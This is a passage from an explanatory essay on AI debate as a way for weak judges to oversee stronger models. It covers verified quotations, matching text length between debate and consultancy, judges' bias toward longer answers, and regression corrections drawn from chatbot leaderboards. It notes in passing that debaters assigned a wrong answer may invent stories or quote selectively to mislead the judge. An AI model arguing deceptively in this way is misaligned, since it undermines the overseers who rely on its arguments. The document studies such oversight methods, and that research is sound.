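where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Adjusting a verdict cannot make it more informative about the right answer than the transcript was. The size of the correction comes from other debates, which contain no information about this captain or this radio. A correction can still be useful if the evidence is in the transcript and length distracted the judge from it, but it cannot add a missing passage.

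A careless correction for length could penalise debaters for quoting evidence. Quotations add words, so length partly mediates their effect, and correcting for total word count removes some of the benefit the debater earned by quoting. An experimenter could reduce this problem by counting only the words outside verified quotations, but the count would still include the words used to explain them.

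### Questions with no text to quote

A string-match checker needs a source that both sides accept. Khan and colleagues expect that without it, a debater with the wrong answer would make up a story in which that answer is correct. They limit their conclusions to debates where debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

In their own earlier tests without a hidden text, GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten standard benchmarks. Debate was less accurate than the best single-model method on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues on tasks without a hidden text were mixed. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls the lack of positive results on such closed-book questions "a little bit disappointing".

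Quotations may not account for the whole difference. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* lists three studies, by Radhakrishnan et al., Khan et al. and Kenton et al., in which the story was hidden from the judge, and in all of them the judge received verified quotations. Moving to a benchmark without a source text removes both the quotations and the judge's dependence on the debaters. A judge who already knows a lot about a question has less to gain from a debate about it. The three-format experiment is better evidence that quotations themselves help, because the story was hidden in every format.

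Other subjects need other kinds of evidence. Michael and colleagues propose that debaters run programs when they argue about code, link to web pages on open-ended questions, and perhaps suggest real experiments on unsettled scientific questions. Khan and colleagues mention simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Like a verified quote, each of these would give the judge evidence that the debater did not write.

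On some questions the judge can check the debaters' claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems and limits its conclusions to settings where a judge can verify intermediate steps. An accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that debate improved on the baselines with several pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge. Some weaker judges did not benefit because they summarised the critic's reasoning without really engaging with it. Even when a critic points to a particular faulty line of code, the judge still has to check it.

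Some knowledge is hard to check in any of these ways. A model may have learned a fact in training and be unable to name a source for it. Michael and colleagues also raise the example of an expert's intuition, which may rest on thousands of examples, too many to present in a short argument. A debater who relies on knowledge like this may be right but have no evidence to show the judge.

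## Turn limits and equal amounts of text across protocols

A word cap can keep two debaters' arguments about equal in length, but it does not make a consultancy as long as a debate. If each debater or consultant may write up to 150 words per round, the judge reads up to 300 words per round in a debate and up to 150 in a consultancy. Debate may then produce more accurate verdicts just because the judge has more to read. This could happen even without verbosity bias, since twice the text can contain twice the evidence.

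### A budget of 900 words

Khan and colleagues gave both debate and consultancy three rounds and a limit of 900 words. The two debaters write six arguments in total, of up to 150 words each, while a consultant writes three of up to 300. The consultant's target for each argument is also twice a debater's (200 words rather than 100), as is the minimum (140 rather than 70), so a transcript from either protocol should contain between 420 and 900 words of argument.

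The arguments alone can use up the text budget, so the judge's questions add to the total length. Every consultancy included these questions, and GPT-4-Turbo asked them when a human judge only read the finished transcript. Half of the debate conditions had no questions, so if the lengths still differed, the consultancies were probably longer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate with debates than with consultancies, even though the debates were about a third shorter.

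Khan and colleagues adopted the budget only after five experiments with human judges. In the fifth, consultants apparently had the same limits per argument as debaters, which would have made the debates twice as long as the consultancies. Experiment 6, which began on 7 December 2023, used the new budget to test whether debate had been winning because its transcripts were longer. The team collected 318 judgements on 16 questions.

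Debate still led to more accurate judgements, as it did in every experiment that compared the two protocols. But Experiment 6 was small. If half the judgements were on debates, and accuracy was close to the 88% and 78% of the main experiment, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be at least eight percentage points. The team also changed the debaters' prompt and had the models refine their drafts after criticism, so the experiment can't show how much of debate's earlier lead came from length. Measuring that would have required the same models to argue the same questions with and without the doubled limit.

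The main experiment is better evidence. It used the same budget, so a larger amount of argument cannot explain debate's lead. The experiment had 953 judgements on 47 questions, and the lead was statistically significant both when people read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they asked questions themselves (p = 0.048).

### Up to six rounds

Another way to test the effect of extra text is to let debates run longer. Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo arguing and several models judging. Debate judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. If debate worked mainly by giving the judge more to read, longer debates should have helped.

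Consultancy, however, improved with more rounds. The team suspects that judges defer less to a consultant after asking more questions. Consultants became less persuasive over time whichever answer they defended, but accuracy rose because the drop was larger for those defending the wrong one.

Debate's lead over consultancy therefore depends on the number of rounds, even when both protocols have the same number of words. The lead should be larger after one round than after six. Khan and colleagues measured it after three rounds, and testing both protocols at one shared word limit cannot show how the lead changes at other lengths.

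It is less clear why longer debates did not help. The team infers that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive in later rounds, and thinks better quotations from the other side would counteract this. But another of its analyses seems to contradict that inference. When GPT-4-Turbo rated draft arguments for best-of-16 sampling, its ratings fell in later rounds for the wrong side and rose for the right side. This pattern may not hold in real debates, because the model compared each draft with a placeholder opponent that only asserted that its own answer was best.

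The team chose three rounds so that a debater can attack the opponent's case in the second round and defend its own in the third. The human judges who answered its survey might have accepted more rounds. None usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three would be useful. The six-round test used only model judges, so it does not show whether extra rounds would help human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also uses three rounds, with a word limit in the prompt.

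### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

An experimenter can also fix the judge's reading time and vary the reading material. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, most of them science fiction. They could use up to 500 characters per argument and had to support each one with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters. They earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer.

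The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the full story, which was typically about 5,000 words long. Some saw only the story. Others also saw the excerpts for both answers, with or without the arguments, and could click an excerpt to jump to its place in the story.

Excerpts improved judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the team's tests for being tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments.

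Reading arguments left judges less time for the story, which might have cancelled out the arguments' benefit. But most judges did not use all their time. The median judge who saw arguments answered after 57 seconds, and in pilot tests, giving judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference.

Parrish and colleagues also fitted a regression that bears on verbosity bias. Judges chose an argument's answer 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in the argument, and 4.2 points more often for every extra excerpt. The team measured both effects relative to how often judges chose the same answer when they saw only the story. This controls for the appeal an answer has without any argument, but longer arguments may still have been better ones. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so a preference for length would not have consistently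 favoured the wrong side.

In this study, each writer argued without seeing the other side's case, and the team suspected that debate needs an exchange. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore had new writers attack the existing arguments. They selected the 16 best of 32 judges in a pilot and gave them five minutes for each judgement, which the pilot suggested was enough for both the arguments and the story. Judges could decline to answer. At first the scoring rewarded them for doing so if they were less than 60% sure, and later if they were less than 75% sure. These are the verdicts after the second turn:

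| Confidence needed to answer | What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments had a significant effect on accuracy. With the looser scoring rule, judges who read arguments were confidently wrong slightly more often, although this could be chance.

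### Why later studies found gains

Michael and colleagues found gains a year later with questions from the same collection, and their debaters were also people, so the switch to AI debaters cannot be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges. The earlier judges could search it themselves, so they had less need of someone to find the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly notes that in research with these stories, debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the text. Some of the gain would then come from finding evidence rather than testing claims.

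The later debates also ran for more rounds, and judges could question the debaters. That may have helped human judges, but model judges did best after one or two rounds, so more rounds are not a general explanation.

The studies also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts chosen by both sides. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues asked whether two opposed debaters are better than one consultant, which is a much weaker baseline than excerpts from both sides. When Khan and colleagues made a comparison similar to Parrish's, their model judge was also more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. The early and later results therefore agree on whether adding arguments helps, and the amount of text cannot explain them, because the judges who read less did at least as well.

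Arnesen and colleagues devised a baseline between consultancy and debate, called double consultancy. As in a debate, the judge reads speeches for both answers together, but neither speaker has seen the other's. A difference in accuracy between double consultancy and debate therefore shows how much refutation contributes. But the researchers trained the consultants separately from the debaters, to win on their own, so the two sets of speeches may also differ in other ways.

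Replies can also make verdicts less accurate. Elasky and Nakasako compared the two formats on programming and reasoning tasks in February 2026. When two speakers made their cases separately, the judge changed 4.6% of the verdicts it had given without any speeches. When the speakers debated, it changed 21%, and 76% of those changes reduced accuracy. Both formats had two speakers, so the number of speakers cannot account for the difference.

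### Giving the other protocol more to work with

Recent experiments often have a proposer write a solution, a critic assess it, and a judge decide whether it is correct. The critic adds text, so a fair test has to let the proposer write a comparable amount of extra text when there is no critic.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies how to train models through debate, ran an experiment in 2026 with 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in a language that a computer can check). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The team used these estimates to simulate best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-rated of N solutions, and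 measured how often the selected solutions were correct rather than the judge's accuracy.

As a control, the team removed the critic and let the proposer think for longer before answering, with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal. This improved the solutions on all three benchmarks, but debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI. On miniF2F-Lean, longer thinking did better than debate, and adding a rebuttal to the critique reduced accuracy. The team thinks these proofs depend more on long chains of uninterrupted reasoning.

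This control matches how much text the models may generate, not how much the judge reads. On the programming problems, the judge in the control saw only the problem and the finished solution, whereas in a debate it also saw the critique and rebuttal. The result suggests that debate is a good use of computing power on two of the three tasks, but it doesn't show that a judge given the same amount of other text would do worse.

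The team also let the judge reason before giving its verdict on LiveCodeBench. This made a noticeable difference only when there was no critic, and even then it helped less than the stronger model's critiques and rebuttals. These comparisons are suggestive at best because they used only ten programming problems.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, comes closer to matching what the judge reads across protocols. It used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In consultancy, a proposer defended its own solution over two rounds. Debate added a critic that was free to agree. The team scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate beat consultancy on three of five pairs of models and had no effect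 on the other two. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which adds mathematics, reports gains on five of eight pairs.

The team then removed all the later speeches, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening. On the three pairs where debate helped, the judge did just as well and 94–99% of its verdicts stayed the same, so the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A judge who reads one critique probably has no more text than one who reads two rounds of a consultant's defence, so the critique must have helped because of its content. In many cases it gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail.

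A consultant's additional speeches, by contrast, made judges more likely to approve a solution whether or not it was correct. Adding a second, independent consultant did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems either. The team has not run this control on the puzzles.

These results concern individual verdicts, and the team does not claim that rebuttals are useless in training. The results also leave open whether rebuttals matter when the debaters have evidence the judge cannot see. A critic can point to a flaw in a visible program in the first message, but a debater who quotes half a sentence from a hidden story can mislead the judge until the opponent quotes the rest.

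### Equal words, unequal information

Suppose that a quotation and its explanation take 75 words. Khan and colleagues' word limit then allows twelve quotations per transcript. A consultant will use all twelve to support one answer, and the last six will probably be weaker than the first six. In a debate, each side can present its best six, and the first quotation for the opposing answer may settle the question. The debate is therefore likely to be more informative, even though the two transcripts are equally long.

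Adjusting for this difference would be a mistake. Debate is supposed to work by having an opponent supply what a consultant leaves out, so this information is a mediator of debate's effect. Giving both protocols the same total amount of text removes debate's advantage in length without removing the benefit of having two sides.

The same budget can also restrict debate more than consultancy. If an explanation takes 200 words and only makes sense as a whole, a consultant can give it in one argument, but a debater has to compress it or spread it over two rounds.

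*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports an accident of this kind in debates where several small models discuss a question and answer it themselves, with no weaker judge. In a pilot on graduate-level science questions, debate beat a control that sampled independent answers by four percentage points. But the software had failed to recognise some model names and had given those models a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens instead of 40,960. The cap was the same for both methods but hurt the control more, because models ran out of tokens before finishing their single attempt. For some models, only 60% of the control's answers were usable. With the full budget, debate scored 54.3% and the control 54.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

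An experimenter who sets equal budgets should therefore check how often turns in each protocol reach the limit. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, this would mean comparing how many drafts from consultants and from debaters the filter discarded or truncated.

### Adjusting for the length of the transcript

Experimenters could instead let each protocol run to its natural length and try to remove the effect of length by regression. Suppose they model accuracy as

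accuracy = α + βD + γL

where D is 1 for a debate and 0 for a consultancy, and L is the total number of words. β is the advantage of debate at equal length, and γ is the effect of each additional word. If every debate has 900 words and every consultancy 450, then L = 450 + 450D, and the model becomes

accuracy = (α + 450γ) + (β + 450γ)D

The data determine only the sum β + 450γ. If debate leads by ten points, the protocol could account for the whole lead, or it could have no effect and each extra hundred words could add about 2.2 points. Running more debates and consultancies of the same lengths would not distinguish between these explanations.

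Real transcripts vary in length, so a regression can estimate the effect of length, but the variation may be too small. If the same limits applied to both protocols, debates in the long condition of Khan and colleagues' fifth experiment would have had 1,800 to 2,100 words, and consultancies 900 to 1,050. The regression would have to estimate γ from differences of at most 300 words within a protocol, then apply it to a gap of at least 750 words between protocols. The data would not show whether additional words had the same effect across that gap.

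Differences in length within a protocol can also be misleading. Michael and colleagues' judges could continue when they were unsure, so their longest sessions probably concerned the hardest questions. A regression might then show that longer transcripts go with lower accuracy, even if every extra round helped. Because the consultancies were longer than the debates, adjusting for length would wrongly raise their estimated accuracy and understate debate's lead.

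Experimenters can avoid this by choosing each transcript's length at random from overlapping ranges for the two protocols. The regression would then compare debates and consultancies of similar length. It would still need a separate γ for each protocol, since extra rounds helped Khan and colleagues' consultancies but not their debates. With a single γ, it would average the two effects and give a misleading estimate of debate's lead at most lengths.

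## Adjusting verdicts by regression after the debate

A regression can also correct for differences in length between the two sides of a debate. The method comes from chatbot evaluation, where a judge compares two answers much as a debate judge compares two arguments.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks chatbots on the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, the chatbot and a fixed baseline model each write an answer, and a model judge gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied the benchmark in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The judge favored long answers so strongly that developers could raise a win rate just by telling their chatbot to give more detail. The team therefore estimated what each win rate would have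 been if the chatbot's answers had been as long as the baseline's.

### The length-controlled win rate

The team fitted this model to the judge's preferences:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Here m is the tested chatbot, b the baseline and x the instruction. The terms in the square brackets add up to the log-odds z, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Log-odds are 0 in an even contest and positive for the favourite. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts them to a probability.

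The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in overall strength between the two chatbots, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The length term is φ tanh(d/σ), where d is the length of the tested chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function is almost a straight line for small differences and levels off at 1 for large ones. It equals 0.76 when d is σ and 0.96 when d is 2σ, so doubling a difference that is already large adds little. Each chatbot has its own φ, which is the most that length can add to the log-odds.

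In the instruction term, γ_x measures how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ measures how strongly a chatbot's chances depend on that difficulty. For example, a baseline that is good at programming is harder to beat on programming tasks. The term accounts for some of the variation between instructions, which makes the other estimates more precise, but it does not correct a bias.

The team first estimated the difficulties γ_x jointly, using every chatbot on the leaderboard, and then fitted θ, φ and ψ for one chatbot at a time. Adding a new chatbot therefore doesn't change the other chatbots' scores. The fitting procedure also keeps φ from growing too large, which makes it harder to exploit the correction by truncating bad answers.

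To get the corrected win rate, the team sets the length term to zero and averages over the instructions:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Two answers of equal length have d = 0, and tanh(0) is 0, so deleting the length term gives the model's prediction for equal lengths. Ignoring the instruction term, suppose a chatbot's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's and its long answers add 0.6 to its log-odds of winning. It then wins logistic(0.2), or 55%, of comparisons, but its corrected win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

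The correction changed some chatbots' results a lot. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, against the baseline's 2,049. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it climbed 20 places. A model from the company Snorkel, which used best-of-16 sampling and averaged 2,616 characters per answer, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

A simpler way to control for length is to compute a chatbot's win rate separately for answers longer than the baseline's and answers shorter than the baseline's, then average the two rates. This needs no formula, but the result becomes unstable when a chatbot almost always writes more than the baseline, because the group of shorter answers is then very small.

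### Agreement with human votes

Dubois and colleagues compared the corrected win rates with Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical. Across the 38 chatbots that appeared on both leaderboards, correcting for length raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the difference was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

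In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with several versions of the Arena ranking. With the February 2024 ranking, the correlation rose from 0.927 to 0.975, much as in the original study. With the August ranking, which covered more chatbots, it rose only from 0.944 to 0.953, but with a length-corrected version of that ranking, it rose from 0.917 to 0.969. The size of the improvement therefore seems to depend on whether the human ranking still contains the voters' preference for long answers.

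This is one reason a model judge can match human votes and still be inaccurate. Voters pick the answer they like better, and they often can't know which answer is correct. If a wrong answer impresses both the voters and the model judge, their rankings will match on that answer. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena ranking a "silver standard" and concede that its voters may focus on surface features.

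A rank correlation also measures only how well whole chatbots are ordered, so a correction can put 38 chatbots in the right order and still be wrong about many individual comparisons. Debate experimenters have a better test, because they can check whether judges' verdicts match the answer key more often after the correction.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to the votes themselves. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds four style features to the Bradley–Terry regression behind the ranking: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The model is

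P(A beats B) = logistic[(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]

where β is a chatbot's strength and each z compares the two answers on one feature. For length, z is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. This makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as almost equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The AlpacaEval formula would treat the two gaps as the same, since both are 20 tokens.

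Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, each γ is the same for all chatbots. LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different sets of features:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that one unit of extra length raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 56%. The same increase in headers raises it by less than one percentage point. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression omits length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression without length attributes part of length's effect to lists. An experimenter who corrects for one style feature but leaves out a related one will make the same mistake.

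After the full correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Correcting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini to 15th.

A debate experimenter cannot simply reuse LMSYS's coefficients, because they describe how people voted on the site in 2024. In Soumik's tests, by contrast, most model judges reacted more strongly to formatting than to padding.

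Arena (the site's current name) later added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression, an extension it calls sentiment control. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone of each chatbot's replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

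The effects of tone depend on the task. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun, which people judging a debate about a detective story don't do. Measuring tone also requires another model, whose classifications may have their own biases.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard that uses the method. On this leaderboard, the left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Scale AI corrects for length, formatting, loading time, and whether the user was already talking to one of the two models. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. The correction moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th, and length alone accounted for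 that drop.

In 2026, Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ongoing conversations. It found that users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and chatbots from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so it added a term to the regression for each bias.

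### A correction with no fixed curve

The tanh curve in AlpacaEval allows only one shape, in which the effect of length grows steadily and then levels off. A real judge might instead like moderately long answers and dislike very long ones. Huang and colleagues do not choose a shape in advance.

They worked mainly with reward models, which score answers and supply the training signal for chatbots. They treat each score as the sum of a true score and a bias that depends only on length:

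score(x) = true score(x) + bias(length of x)

They use local regression to estimate the bias at a given length. The program fits a straight line to the scores of the answers closest to that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then refits the line with less weight on outliers. Repeating this at every length produces a curve that can take any smooth shape. To compare two answers, the program subtracts the difference between their predicted scores from the difference between their actual scores.

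The method needs many scored answers of similar lengths. It also relies on longer answers being, on average, no better than shorter ones. Where they are better, Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the estimated bias, but the experimenter then has to decide how much.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is labelled as better, the best version of the correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. Almost all the models improved, and the largest loss was about one point. The correction reversed more preferences in models whose scores depended more on length. Removing the effect of headers, lists and bold text in the same way raised accuracy by up to 1.86 points.

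RewardBench is closer than the Arena comparison to what debate experimenters need because it labels individual pairs. It shows that correcting for length can make judgments of single pairs more accurate on average. But its pairs are chatbot answers that were not written to win an argument against each other.

A debate version would group debates by how much more one side wrote. Suppose the judge's log-odds for the longer side averaged 0.3 in debates where that side wrote about 60 more words. The experimenter would subtract 0.3 from the log-odds for the longer side in those debates, and a different amount in debates with a larger or smaller gap.

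### A regression for debates

No published debate experiment appears to have corrected its verdicts or its debater ratings for length or style in any of these ways. Liu and colleagues came closest in their study of human judges. They fitted

log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

where X is 1 if they had rewritten side A's arguments, −1 if they had rewritten side B's, and 0 if they had changed neither. The coefficient β measures how far the rewriting moved verdicts. They did not go on to subtract it and ask what the verdicts would have been otherwise. Parrish and colleagues likewise estimated how much extra words helped an argument, without correcting any verdicts. How to apply the correction to debates is therefore a matter of inference from the chatbot work.

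The unit of analysis should be one verdict on one debate. A judge reads three rounds and decides once, so the rounds are not three independent observations. If several judges read the same transcript, or one judge reads it twice with the order of the debaters reversed, those verdicts are not independent either, and the experimenter should allow for this when calculating the margin of error.

A suitable model might be

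log-odds that A wins = (θ_A − θ_B) + s · δ_q + π + φ · tanh(d / σ)

where A is the debater whom the judge sees first. As before, θ is a debater's strength, and d is now the number of words outside verified quotations that A wrote over all rounds, minus the number B wrote. The experimenter could add headers, bold text or tone in the same way as length.

The term s · δ_q accounts for which answer each debater was assigned to defend. Here δ_q measures how much easier it is to defend the answer that the dataset lists first for question q than the other one, and s is 1 if A defends the first-listed answer and −1 if B does. The term serves the same purpose as instruction difficulty in AlpacaEval, and the experimenter does not need to know which answer is right.

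With an answer key, the experimenter could estimate two strengths for each debater, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. Arena describes an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows several coefficients per competitor. For supervision, the gap between the two strengths matters more than either alone, because a debater that is equally persuasive on both sides does not help the judge, however high its rating.

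The constant π measures the advantage of appearing first. Order can strongly affect model judges' verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that their judges sometimes chose the debater labelled A even after the two debaters' arguments were swapped. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side spoke last.

Experimenters can often balance side and order by design instead of estimating their effects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did so in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which had four models debate 145 subjective questions. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, each pair debated both sides of every question, and the judge read each debate in both orders. When the debaters took turns, the order could not be swapped, because the second speaker's replies would have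 made no sense before the arguments they answered. The second speaker had a significant advantage in that format, so a regression on such debates would need a term for speaking last.

Balancing sides and reading order does not remove the effect of length, because a wordy debater writes longer arguments on both sides of a question, and they are longer in whatever order the judge reads them. Carro and colleagues told debaters to write about 200 words per turn and calculated the ratings from wins, ties and losses.

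The coefficient φ should be specific to the judge and the judging prompt, because Soumik's padding scores varied with both.

### What counts as the same debater

A regression can only separate length from strength if a debater's arguments vary in length. In Khan and colleagues' six-player tournament, each player had a fixed word target. A regression that estimated a separate strength for each player would have almost no variation in length left to estimate the effect of length. One that estimated a single strength for the three versions of GPT-4-Turbo, and another for the versions of Claude 2.1, would attribute the differences between versions to length. The corrected ranking therefore depends on whether the experimenter treats a debater that writes 300 words as a different debater or as the same one writing more.

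Leaving the debaters' strengths out of the regression altogether would be worse. Andy Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 Arena votes with a regression that included features of the text, such as word count and formatting, but not which chatbots wrote the answers. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when he included only closely matched chatbots. Much of the apparent effect of length was probably due to better chatbots also writing more.

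An experimenter could estimate φ from debates between two copies of the same model, then use it to correct a tournament between different models with the same judge. Because the copies are equally strong, the estimate would not mix the effect of length with that of a debater's general ability, although the longer argument might still be the better one in a given debate.

### How many debates the estimate needs

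The regression needs many debates to measure a judge's preference for length precisely. If verdicts are about evenly split, each comes from a separate debate, and length differences follow a bell curve, the standard error of φ is roughly 3.2 / √n, where n is the number of debates. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.44 with 200 debates and about 0.20 with 1,000. If the true value of φ is 0.6, 200 debates can be enough to detect that the judge favours length, but the strength of the preference remains very uncertain. Estimating debater strengths from the same data widens the margin further.

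Estimating the effect of wordiness precisely can take many verdicts. Liu and colleagues planned for about 80 people to judge debates with a wordier side, and their confidence interval for the effect was 23 percentage points wide. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a chatbot, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred data points were enough for their correction, but they were correcting numerical scores, which contain more information than a win or a loss. A debate experimenter can get some of that extra information by recording the judge's probability instead of only its choice.

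Experiments with model judges can reach these numbers. Carro and colleagues' simultaneous format gives 12 debates for each of 145 questions, or 1,740 debates, and twice as many verdicts. The numbers are harder to reach with human judges, since even Khan and colleagues' main experiment collected fewer than 1,000 judgements, including those on consultancies. Free software for the regression is available. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the package used for the Arena rankings, which can include style features and works for any contest between pairs.

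A word cap makes the effect of length harder to estimate. Suppose φ is 0.6 when length differences have a standard deviation of 40 words. If a strict cap reduces the standard deviation to 10 words, a typical difference has about a quarter of the effect, and φ falls to about 0.15. With 1,000 debates, the margin of error is still 0.20, so the experimenter could not tell this effect from zero. The effect would also matter less, because the cap would have removed most of it.

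### Correcting a rating and correcting one verdict

The length-controlled win rate leaves individual preferences unchanged. Dubois and colleagues fit a model to all the preferences, drop the length term and calculate a new average from the remaining terms. A corrected debater rating would work the same way, with θ as the rating. If the correction is too large in some debates and too small in others, the errors partly cancel out over a tournament.

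To correct a single verdict, the experimenter subtracts the estimated effect of length from the judge's log-odds in that debate. With only one debate, errors cannot cancel out as they could across many. The correction is also impossible if the judge only names a winner, because there is no number to subtract from.

In an invented debate, the judge gives debater A a 62% chance of being right. A wrote 150 words and B wrote 90. Earlier debates with this judge gave a scale σ of 40 words and a coefficient φ of 0.6.

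| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's log-odds for A | ln(0.62 / 0.38) | 0.49 |
| Standardised length difference | (150 − 90) / 40 | 1.5 |
| Estimated effect of length | 0.6 × tanh(1.5) | 0.54 |
| Corrected log-odds for A | 0.49 − 0.54 | −0.05 |
| Corrected probability for A | logistic(−0.05) | 0.49 |

The verdict flips from A to B. Only fairly close verdicts can flip like this, because the correction never exceeds φ. If φ is 0.6, any verdict the judge gives with more than 65% confidence will stand, however long the winning argument was.

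The verdict flips to B only if the coefficient is larger than 0.54. If the experimenter estimated 0.6 from 1,000 debates, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8, and A's corrected probability could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.44. The experimenter would need about 11,000 debates to exclude values below 0.54. Even then, a probability of 0.49 is practically a tie, and calling the question undecided would be more honest than awarding it to B.

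The judge's 62% also has to be calibrated. Khan and colleagues found their model judges overconfident and their human judges underconfident. Suppose this judge's log-odds are typically twice as large as its record justifies. Then its log-odds of 0.49 should be about 0.24, and the same correction would bring A's chances down to 43%. The experimenter should therefore recalibrate the judge's probabilities before combining them with a coefficient estimated from wins and losses.

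Evidence that such flips make verdicts more accurate would justify the flip. An experimenter can test this by applying the correction to debates with known answers that were not used to estimate φ, and looking only at the verdicts that changed. Since there are two possible answers, every flip either corrects a mistake or creates one. If 100 verdicts flip, at least 61 of the new ones should be right before the experimenter can be reasonably sure that the improvement is not due to chance. The test debates should also have the same judge, the same prompt and similar debaters as the debates in which the correction will be used.

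Such a test would support flipping verdicts like this one in general, but A's 60 extra words might still contain the explanation that settles this question.

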